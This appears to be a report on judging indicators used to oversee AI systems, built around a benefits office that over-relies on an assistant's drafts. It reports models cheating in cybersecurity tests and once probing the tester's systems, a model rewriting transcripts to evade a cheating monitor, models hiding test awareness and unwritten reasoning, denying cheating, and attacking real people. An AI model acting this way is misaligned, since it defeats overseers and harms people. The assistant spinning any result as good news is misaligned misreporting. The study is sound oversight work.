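So far the inspector has needed little new evidence. Suppose the inspector now draws 300 refusals at random from the quarter and asks a panel of experienced staff to decide them again. The panel sees the original files but not the assistant's drafts, because a draft could sway the panel in the same way as it may have swayed the caseworker. The panel concludes that 36 of the refusals were wrong, which is 12%. Chance in the choice of claims gives a margin of error:

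0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 300) = 0.12 ± 0.037

So the true share is probably between about 8% and 16%. If the agency refused 4,000 claims that quarter, it wrongly turned down roughly 320 to 640 people.

How can caseworkers change only 4% of drafts if 12% of refusals are wrong? The override rate depends both on how many drafts contain mistakes and on how many of those mistakes caseworkers notice:

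override rate = (share of drafts with mistakes × share of mistakes caught) + changes for other reasons

Very different offices can therefore produce the same 4%. For simplicity, the table assumes that refusals resemble other drafts and that every correction is right.

| Drafts with mistakes | Mistakes caught | Drafts changed only for style | Override rate | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
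| 4% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 5% | 80% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| 16% | 25% | 0% | 4% | 12% |
| 12% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 12% |

The assistant assumed that the office was like the first row, but the panel's result fits the last two rows. Even if every change was a real correction, caseworkers caught only 4 of every 16 mistakes, or 25%. The margin of error puts that maximum between 20% and 33%. If some of the changes were stylistic, caseworkers caught fewer mistakes. In the last row, they only tidy the wording and no longer check the substance.

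The 12% figure needs the same scrutiny as the 4%. It measures wrong refusals, and over-reliance is only one cause of those. A caseworker might have changed a correct draft into a wrong decision, or the claimant's file might have lacked a document that arrived later. The inspector can check how many of the 36 wrong refusals were drafts that caseworkers approved without changes. If it was 34, the drafts were the source of nearly all the mistakes. It would also help to know how often caseworkers wrongly refused claims before the assistant arrived. If that was also 12%, they may be no less careful than before.

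The panel can be wrong too. If a second panel decided 100 of the same claims and disagreed with the first on six, some of the 36 would probably be cases where reasonable people disagree. The inspector also can't learn anything about wrong approvals from the sample.

When two measures give conflicting results, the conflict alone isn't enough to tell which one is wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had very different power-seeking scores on questions written by people and on questions written by models. In the claims office, the inspector has a reason to prefer the panel's result to the override rate, because the panel looked for mistakes and the override rate only counts changes.

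Agreement between two measures can also mislead, if both respond to the same irrelevant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses this problem for tests of what language models can do. Social scientists often explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. When they apply this method to language models, one ability tends to dominate, and it appears to be little more than model size. Computer scientists predict scores from model size more directly, but their method ignores measurement error and fits the particular tests too closely.

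Kearns combined the two in a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences several hidden capabilities, and those capabilities, together with measurement error, produce the scores. When Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, the dominant factor disappeared. After accounting for complexity, the model fitted the data better than the social scientists' method did, and it predicted scores on tests outside the original set more accurately than the computer scientists' method did.

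This is a promising way to separate a construct from whatever else moves the scores, but it needs results from many systems on many tests, and the inspector has only one assistant and a few measures. The model also predicts scores on other benchmarks, not harm to claimants. But the same problem with shared causes could easily arise in the claims office. The override rate, the length of caseworkers' comments and the number of files they open might all fall together in a busy month, and their agreement would then reflect workload.

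### Run the indicator on known cases

A known-case test is usually the most direct check. The agency could look for an office whose timestamps show caseworkers approving nearly every draft within five seconds. Nobody can review a disability claim that fast, so over-reliance is almost certain. The office's override rate would be close to zero, so by the assistant's reasoning it would be the safest office in the agency. That result alone would be enough to reject the indicator.

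*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a more demanding known-case test of a monitor for cheating. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. It cheats if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that runs the test. The monitor is a language model that reads the record of each attempt and labels any cheating. Staff revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it misses. Every model they studied tried to cheat at least some of the time.

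AISI presents its rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss some cheating. How far the true rate lies from the reported one depends on both kinds of error:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of known cases caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a monitor flags 6% of attempts and catches 75% of known cheating. If it never flags an honest attempt, the true cheating rate is 6 / 75 = 8%. But if it wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts, the true rate is 4 / 73, or about 5.5%, so the 6% is no longer a lower bound. Reducing false alarms therefore matters as much as looking for missed cases.

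Known cases also tend to be easy to detect, since someone has already found them. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blatant cheating and 40% of subtle cheating. If 80 of 100 known examples are blatant, it will catch 84% of the known examples. If only half of real cheating is blatant, it will catch about 68% of that cheating. An overseer can reduce this problem by asking people to create subtle cases, although they can only create cases they have thought of.

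Another option is to include tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so that any success must involve cheating. AISI once did this by accident, when a mistake in the set-up made one task impossible. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

Models may also behave differently when they know what a test is for. thezvi quotes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 a known fault by training it to seek reward by any means. The model cheated often on a set of coding tasks called ImpossibleCode, but significantly less when the instructions described the tasks as a test of cheating. An overseer who announced the purpose of a known-case test could therefore underestimate the fault.

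A known-case test should cover every step between the raw records and the final figure. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report includes tests of the filter that screens its coding monitor's alerts, a step the company had not tested in February. The filter reduced false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it discarded most of the real problems the monitor had caught. In those cases, a count of the alerts that reach a researcher would have been far too low, however good the monitor was.

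The same idea would give the agency a better indicator. The inspector could put 100 drafts with planted mistakes into caseworkers' queues and block any of those decisions from reaching a claimant. The share that caseworkers correct would measure over-reliance much more directly than the override rate. If they corrected 20, that would fit the panel's findings. Caseworkers should know that such tests happen but not which drafts are tests.

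### Which defects should disqualify an indicator

Every proxy is imperfect, so inspectors have to work with imperfect ones. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) consider what European regulators may reasonably require of AI developers. They suggest that a useful evaluation should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes, bear on the specific risk and follow sound measurement practice. They treat these as matters of degree, and an evaluation that covers only part of a risk can still be suitable.

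One example is a test called HonestCyberEval, which gives a model the sections of code that contain a planted weakness. Real attackers don't get this help, so success is only a weak sign of danger. But a model that fails even with the help is unlikely to succeed without it. Failure is therefore more informative than success, and a regulator can use the test as a low-effort first screen.

Some of the override rate's defects are also tolerable. A larger sample reduces random error, and a fixed mix of claims removes the seasonal effect. Overseers can also allow for missing records if they know how many are missing. If the records lacked 5% of refusals and the panel found 12% of the rest wrong, the true share of wrong refusals would be at most 0.95 × 12% + 5% = 16.4%, even if every missing refusal was wrong.

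A different kind of defect is a reading that improves as the risk gets worse. Suppose caseworkers have stopped checking in 30% of offices, and 95% of those offices have an override rate below 5%. Among offices where caseworkers still check carefully, 60% have a rate that low, because the others receive worse drafts. The chance that an office with a low rate has stopped checking is then:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 40%

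With these invented figures, a low rate of changes to drafts is a reason to worry more, but the assistant offered it as reassurance. No threshold would fix this. A high rate may still be slightly useful, because caseworkers who change 40% of drafts can't be approving everything unread.

An overseer should also reject an indicator if it leaves out a place where serious harm could happen and nobody can say how large the gap is. Anthropic's February verdict had this defect, although nobody knew it then. Such an indicator may become usable again if the developer can measure what it leaves out.

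An indicator also shouldn't count if the assistant could present every possible result as good news. The assistant calls a low override rate a sign of accurate drafts. If the rate rose to 20%, it could call that a sign of active supervision, and both explanations would sound reasonable. The inspector can ask in advance which result would show that over-reliance is high. If the assistant can't name one, the inspector can't use the indicator to detect over-reliance.

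Finally, an indicator shouldn't depend on the system admitting its faults. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. An admission is still worth following up, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that nothing happened.

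Rejecting the override rate makes the inspector's job more time-consuming. If each re-decided claim takes 45 minutes, a sample of 300 takes 225 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time, while the assistant can count changed drafts in seconds. The agency could keep the count for planning its staffing and use the panel less often, perhaps once a quarter, but it can't substitute the count for the panel in the months between.

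## Fixing the indicator and its threshold before the results are seen

Suppose the inspector's panel decides another sample of refused claims next quarter and finds that 7% of the refusals were wrong. The claims office could call that acceptable because the claims were unusually hard, while the inspector could call it alarming because some claimants will wait months for money they are owed. They have no good way to settle the argument if nobody said beforehand what share would be too high. Pre-registration settles it early by recording the whole plan before anyone sees the results.

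If the indicator and its threshold are fixed before the results are seen, nobody can quietly pick the most flattering of several measures, time periods or cut-offs. Picking that way would bias the result, just as choosing the lowest of ten readings does. An outsider can also compare the original plan with the reported results.

But registering an indicator early doesn't make it a good one. If the assistant had registered the rule "5% or less means low risk", another quarter at 4% would pass, even if caseworkers were still missing three mistakes in four. Registration doesn't stop a designer from choosing a lenient test either. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model commits to his investigation in advance and reports whatever it finds, so he could easily register it.

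Researchers usually register a drug trial before its results exist, but the agency's logs already exist. The assistant could compute the override rate for every past quarter in seconds, then propose a threshold just above those rates. Registering the threshold therefore does little unless it will be applied to records that don't exist yet or that the assistant can't read.

### Heart trials before and after registration

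The best-known evidence on registration comes from medicine. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry in which researchers name a trial's primary outcome, such as deaths or heart attacks, before they report results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded between 1970 and 2012. They counted a trial as large if its direct costs exceeded $500,000 a year, and found 55 published trials that met their criteria.

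| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The later trials also give a hint about the cause. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, not far from the earlier 57%.

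Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the drop. They found little support for the rival explanation that later trials faced tougher comparisons, since 60% of the early trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes a further benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Most of the later trials also received their first funding before 2000, so researchers probably registered many of them partway through.

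Low success rates are common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 such trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. With only 25 trials in the later group, the 8% may be partly due to chance. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but how much is unknown.

### Researchers who switched outcomes anyway

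Registering a plan doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that lets researchers change a trial's outcomes only if they disclose and explain the change. The team compared each article with the plan from before the trial began and counted openly declared changes as correct.

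Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that broke the guidelines. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying that they were new. *COMPare* doesn't establish how many of the changes made a treatment look better. An earlier review that it cites found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials where researchers had checked.

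The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of them, and two journals rejected every letter they received. Goldacre and colleagues only wanted researchers to declare changes, but some editors seemed to think that they objected to any change. The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", which would be a fair reply to someone who wanted to forbid changes. Goldacre and colleagues had added two outcomes to their own study after it began, and said so.

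*The New England Journal of Medicine* suggested that interested readers could compare the plan and the article themselves. Each comparison took the team between one and seven hours, so few readers will make one. An AI overseer who accepts registrations should therefore name someone to make the comparison and give them the time to do it and the power to reject a report. The plan should also have only one official version, because the team found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period for one trial.

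### A registration for the override rate

The inspector already has good reason to drop the override rate. But suppose the agency wants to give it another quarter. A registration might look like this, with invented dates and figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Caseworkers approve mistakes in the assistant's drafts that they would not have made on their own, and claimants lose benefits they are owed |
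| Indicator | Drafts in which a caseworker changes the decision, the amount or the payment date, divided by all drafts |
| Other measures considered | Nine, listed in an appendix with the reasons for dropping them |
| Date and data | Registered on June 15; covers all drafts from July 1 to September 30 |
| Results already seen | Last quarter's override rate (4%) and share of wrong refusals (12%) |
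| Missing records | Report how many; calculate the rate once counting them as changed and once as unchanged |
| Analysis | Separate rates for simple and complicated claims, using a script stored with the registration |
| The assistant's claim | A rate of 5% or less means that over-reliance is low |
| Check on the claim | A panel decides 300 refusals again, drawn at random after September 30, without seeing the drafts |
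| Result that counts as failure | The rate is 5% or less and the panel finds 24 or more wrong refusals |
| What follows from failure | The agency stops citing a low override rate as evidence of safety |
| Who may amend the plan | Only the inspector, in writing and with reasons, before October 1; later analyses appear separately, labelled as later |
| Who compares plan and report | A named auditor from outside the claims office |

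The failure entry is the most important, because without it the assistant could explain any rate as good news. The cut-off of 24 is 8% of the sample. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of claims, the sample will contain 24 or more wrong refusals about 2% of the time. If they still wrongly refuse 12%, the panel will find fewer than 24 only about 1% of the time. The cut-off therefore separates a tolerable quarter from a repeat of the last one fairly well. Setting it in advance also means that if the panel finds 27, nobody can argue that the cut-off should have been 30.

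The inspector could also register a threshold for when the agency may blame over-reliance for the wrong refusals, based on how many of them came from drafts that caseworkers approved unchanged.

### What happened to Anthropic's thresholds for AI research

Developers also set thresholds in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires stricter safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities. One of these is the ability to do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. No single test can measure that, so the company set threshold scores on shorter research and engineering tasks. As long as a model stayed below them, Anthropic could rule out the capability without much argument.

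In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those scores. The company still concluded that the model lacked the capability. It relied mainly on qualitative impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks, and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. (A later section deals with the survey's flaws.)

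There is a reasonable case for this decision. The task scores were only early proxies. A model that fails at short tasks almost certainly can't do a researcher's whole job, but one that succeeds may still lose track of a project that lasts several weeks. Reaching the scores therefore removed an easy way to rule out the capability, but didn't show that the model had it. If Anthropic had treated the scores as final, it might have imposed expensive safeguards because of a test that everyone knew was too easy. It also disclosed the change, as CONSORT would require of a medical trial, and an internal team reviewed and criticised the assessment.

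Anthropic also reduced its dependence on that judgement. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable at these tasks than Opus 4.5, so that compliance would not depend on a subjective view of what a model can do. Each report would meet the standard that the dangerous capability would require.

The first objection is that Anthropic turned to impressions and a survey once the scores could no longer show clearly whether the model had crossed the threshold. The people whose judgement replaced the scores worked for a company that wanted to release the model. The system card's account of the decision doesn't mention any number of "yes" answers, fixed beforehand, that would have counted as crossing the threshold. If two of the 16 people surveyed had said yes, the company could easily have justified following either the two or the majority afterwards. A threshold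 can't constrain a developer much if the developer can replace it with judgement when a model reaches it.

Anthropic's conclusion was probably right on the evidence in the system card. But its process would have been much stronger if it had registered a fallback while the scores were still informative, specifying which harder tasks it would use next, whom it would survey, what it would ask them, and what answers would trigger the safeguards. The company had some warning, since it had already written about Opus 4.5, "Confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult." By August 2026, Anthropic's list of changes to its policy included an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

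### Keeping the details from the system

Unlike a heart drug, a language model might be influenced by the registered plan for its own test, because the plan can end up in its training data. A developer can also train a model directly on a published indicator.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment in which repeated feedback helped the model evade a monitor. Researchers gave Mythos Preview transcripts in which the monitor had reliably caught a model cheating on a task, and asked it to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. With a single attempt, detection rates fell, but the monitor still flagged every kind of cheating often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of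 the detection rates below that level. Anthropic considers the second set-up unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against this monitor, but that reason wouldn't apply to an indicator that a developer does train against.

One partial remedy is to seal the plan. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. The inspector could use it as follows:

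1. Write the plan and add a long random string at the end.
2. Calculate the hash and publish it, with the date, somewhere that neither side controls.
3. Collect the data and report the results.
4. Publish the plan and the random string, so that anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the assistant knew every word of the plan except a threshold between 0.1% and 10.0%, set in steps of 0.1 percentage points, it could hash all 100 possible files and see which code matched.

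A hash proves that a file existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. An interested party could seal 20 plans with different thresholds and later open whichever one the system passed. To prevent this, whoever keeps the register should number the sealed plans and require their authors to open all of them.

Sealing also can't hide information the system already has. The assistant proposed the override rate, so sealing the formula would achieve little. The inspector can still seal the choice of offices, the types of claim and any planted mistakes. The description of the risk should stay public so that a claimants' association can read it and object to any gaps in the plan.

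### Tests that nobody adjusts the model to pass

Keeping tests secret from the model is not enough if the developer keeps rerunning them. In 2025, a critic of Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 objected that the company tested many versions during training, used the results to guide further training, and apparently continued until the model passed most of the tests. Any model released this way passes because training continues until it does. It might be safe, but it might also have learned to behave well only in the situations the tests cover, or it might recognise the tests and hide its faults.

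A small calculation shows how much the procedure matters. Suppose 70% of models are sound, and the developer adjusts every failing model until it passes. If the adjustments only hide the faults, every model passes in the end, and the overseer is exactly as confident as before: 70%. Now add an audit that nobody has used for adjustments, and suppose that it passes 95% of sound models and 20% of faulty ones. A model that passes is sound with probability:

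(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 92%

Some adjustments do fix the fault, so passed tests usually provide some evidence. But the results alone can't show whether an adjustment fixed the fault or only hid it. Anthropic staff who had worked on the assessment replied that they had not adjusted the model very hard to do well on it, and had relied less on tests whose results had fed into training. They also said they had not kept any test entirely aside until the end.

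Anthropic describes a stricter arrangement for Mythos Preview, modelled on the way researchers divide data when they build a predictive model. It has three parts:

- Audits and monitoring serve as the final test. Staff don't train the model on them or try out fixes against them.
- When an audit finds a problem, staff build a small fixed test that recreates it, and use that to compare possible fixes.
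- The training data for the fix come from a third source, which resembles neither the audit nor the small test.

For example, recent models had too often refused to help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance in other training data, which had taught the models to refuse requests written in a certain style. They corrected the imbalance without adding any AI safety requests to the training data, so the model could not simply learn the right answers to them. A later test on such requests could therefore show whether the fix had worked more generally.

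Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk that Mythos Preview had merely learned to do well on its alignment tests. But it also reported that a technical error had given the scoring software access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of the episodes in the reinforcement learning stage of training. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes in that reasoning, because a model under that pressure might learn to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed the way the models reason.

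The separation also weakens over time, because audit findings still determine which problems staff work on. After several models, staff will know roughly what the audits look for, and their fixes will tend to suit the audits. Even an audit that nobody has tuned against can miss problems. Staff found the most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview while using the model for real work, not through the evaluation suite. An outside overseer would also have to inspect Anthropic's training records to confirm that nobody had tuned against the audits.

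### Drawing the test at random

Another approach is to leave the developer unsure what the test will contain. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator cares about many tasks but knows only some of them, and the developer may know of others. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer does best to train for that set, and the evaluator cannot encourage good performance on other tasks.

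If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a private set, the developer does best to train for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely each one seems. This can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. For example, if the developer suspects that the inspector tests claims with missing medical records, it will improve the assistant on those claims even if no such test exists. How well this works depends on how closely the developer's guesses match what matters to the public.

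A single random task gives a very noisy score, though, and every task the evaluator reveals teaches the developer something about the private set. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the harm from this leakage. If there are *N* possible tasks and the evaluator reveals *k* of them in each of *t* rounds, the limit grows in proportion to:

*kt* / (*kt* + *N*)

The table below shows the trade-off after ten rounds with 400 possible tasks. The values in the noise column are approximate and are calculated with the spread of scores on single tasks set to 1.

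| Tasks revealed per round | Noise in each round's score | Leakage after ten rounds, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 32 | 0.18 | 44% |

The evaluator can recover by adding new tasks, for instance from users' complaints or reports of accidents. In the researchers' simulations, the gap between what the developer trained for and what mattered kept growing if the evaluator's task set stayed the same, but rose and then shrank if the evaluator kept correcting the set. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the set slowly, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks work by default.

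These results concern how broadly a developer trains its models, not whether a model hides its faults. They also depend on what the developer believes about the test, which nobody can observe directly. Private tests are harder for outsiders to audit, but sealing would help. The inspector could hash each private test before using it and publish the test after retiring it.

### Models that suspect a test

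Hiding the questions doesn't help much if the system can tell it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars could. Language models have been able to do this for some time. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. The classifiers separated test prompts from real ones and correctly identified existing safety tests as tests.

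Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An overseer who counted only the disclosures would have thought evaluation awareness was falling.

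AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives a figure from December 2026 for a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently as a result. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere also can't use that suspicion to choose when to behave differently. If Mythos 5.2 were equally suspicious during 90% of its ordinary work, for example, its suspicion would do little to distinguish real use from tests. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the model has the same suspicion in real use, and how much the suspicion changes its behaviour.

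According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for audits in which a sense of being tested seemed to influence a real choice. It found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

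Written reasoning may also become a poorer guide. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, says that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when explicitly told to, but it gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, a model that can do more of its thinking unwritten can also suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

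Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real situations as tests. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less weight, since the model may be behaving well because it thinks someone is watching.

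For a system already in use, an overseer can avoid much of this problem by sampling ordinary work after the fact. The assistant will have written all the quarter's drafts before the inspector draws 300 refusals on October 1, and it can't know which ones the panel will see. Treating every claim as a possible test does no harm, because the assistant will then treat sampled and unsampled claims alike. But the inspector learns about wrong refusals only after claimants have received them, so this method can't replace testing before release.

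## Recomputing the indicator from raw records

The inspector's registration stores the assistant's script next to the plan, so nobody can quietly change the calculation later. But this also preserves any mistake in the script, and everyone who follows the plan will repeat it. Someone therefore has to recompute the override rate from the drafts and decisions with less help from the assistant, and how much less depends on which errors the inspector wants to find.

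### Four ways to repeat a measurement

Each method in this table takes less from the assistant than the one above it.

| Method | What the checker still takes from the assistant | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the assistant's code | Definition, labels and code | A misreported figure, missing input files, results that vary from run to run |
| Rewrite the code from the definition | Definition and labels | Bugs, and choices that the definition doesn't mention |
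| Relabel the raw records | Definition | Misclassified cases |
| Redesign the indicator from the description of the risk | Nothing, unless the assistant wrote the records | A poor stand-in for the risk |

Rerunning the script takes almost no effort, and it will catch a typing error in the report or a script that someone ran on only half the quarter. In the claims office, the rerun gives 400 changed drafts out of 10,000, as the assistant reported.

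Next, a programmer who has never seen the script writes a new one from the definition, "the share of drafts that caseworkers change". The programmer has to decide when a change counts. The assistant's code counted only changes that caseworkers made before they signed off a decision. But caseworkers sometimes reopen a claim afterwards, perhaps because the claimant phones or a colleague spots a mistake. The programmer includes claims that caseworkers reopened and changed within 30 days, and finds 220 more:

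(400 + 220) / 10,000 = 6.2%

Both figures are valid counts, because the definition doesn't mention sign-off. But they fall on opposite sides of 5%, the limit the assistant had proposed for low over-reliance.

It is more useful to count the 220 drafts changed after sign-off separately from the 400 changed before it, because a change before sign-off shows a caseworker checking the draft, while a later one usually shows that a caseworker approved a mistake. Of the 620 drafts that caseworkers eventually changed, they changed 65% before sign-off. That share probably overstates how well they catch mistakes, since the re-decided refusals suggest that many mistakes never led anyone to reopen the claim. On the other hand, some of the 220 changes may reflect new medical evidence rather than mistakes.

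To relabel the 400 earlier changes, experienced staff read them without seeing the assistant's classifications. They would count corrected payment dates as real corrections, although the assistant had classified them as style changes. Suppose they conclude that 150 of the 400 changes affected only the wording.

To redesign the indicator, a second team gets only the inspector's description of the risk. The team has no reason to think of the override rate, and might instead plant mistakes in drafts or have a panel decide claims again. Redesign is the only one of the four methods that can expose a bad proxy, because the other three measure the same thing the assistant did. Those three take less work and are still needed to help explain differences in the results. If the second team reports 12% and the assistant 4%, the gap could come from the proxy, the labels or a bug.

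People recomputing the indicator may reintroduce the assistant's choices without noticing. A programmer who asks a model from the same family to write the new script may well get the same cut-off at sign-off.

### How many records to check

All four methods assume that the records are genuine. The inspector can test this by comparing a random sample with something the assistant can't edit, such as the letters that claimants received. If someone has altered 1% of the records, each random check has a 99% chance of landing on a sound one. The chance that 299 checks find at least one altered record is:

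1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ = 95%

When the file is large, the number of checks depends on how rare the alterations are and hardly at all on the file's size.

| Share of records altered | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even if a sample of 299 records is clean, nearly 1% of all the records could still be bad. In the claims office that is almost 100 drafts, and 100 hidden changes would be enough to make an override rate of 5% appear as 4%. An inspector worried about a few well-chosen alterations needs to take a larger sample or concentrate on the drafts that the log records as unchanged, since any hidden changes would be there.

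The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every altered record. If the checker recognises only half of them, detecting that 1% of records were altered takes 598 checks. Someone other than the assistant also has to draw the sample after the records are final, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they repeated auditors' readings unannounced.

### Why competent analysts get different answers

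The programmer's 6.2% came from one small choice. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested how much such choices matter by giving 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same data and the same question. The question was whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain and every referee they had played under in their careers, 146,028 player-referee pairs in total.

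The teams reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the median of 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for players with the darkest skin than for those with the lightest. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The analysts had to decide whether to allow for variables such as a player's position, his league, and how often the referee gives red cards, and the 29 analyses used 21 different combinations. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs, and their colleagues' ratings of their work explained little of the spread in results.

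Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* because many readers had concluded that social science in general isn't credible. Some of the spread in the teams' results may instead come from an imprecise question, and a more exact definition would reduce it. "More likely to give red cards" could mean that dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or that they get more for the same conduct in the same position, and teams that answer different questions should get different answers.

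The override rate has the same problem. With only two choices, whether to include reopened claims and whether to leave out changes of wording, the same records give four rates:

| | Changes before sign-off only | Reopened claims included |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Changes of wording left out | 2.5% | 4.7% |

This assumes that none of the 220 later changes affected only the wording. Ten yes-or-no choices would give 1,024 versions. The inspector can have a program calculate all the defensible ones and report the range. If they all fall on the same side of the threshold, the choices don't affect the decision. Here one of the four versions is over 5%, so somebody has to argue for a definition, preferably before the next quarter's results arrive.

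The choice of how to combine results can also change a conclusion. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) presents the Systemic Risk Index, which rates 18 models on four risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The index draws on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks but uses only altered versions, because models may have seen the originals in training. Each item appears in four variations, such as a paraphrase or a change from formal to casual language, and inside an invented workplace scenario. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

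Users can switch between an average score and a worst-case score, which counts only the model's lowest score on any version of each item. Suppose a model scores 100 on an item's scenario and on three of its four variations, but 0 on the fourth. The variations average 75, and averaging that with the scenario's 100 gives the item a score of 87.5. Its worst-case score is 0.

Under the worst-case rule, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A fall in itself is no surprise, because the lowest of several numbers can never be higher than their average. But the falls were uneven enough to change how some models compare:

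| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| GLM 5.2 | 79.7 | 58.0 | 21.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 77.4 | 59.3 | 18.1 |

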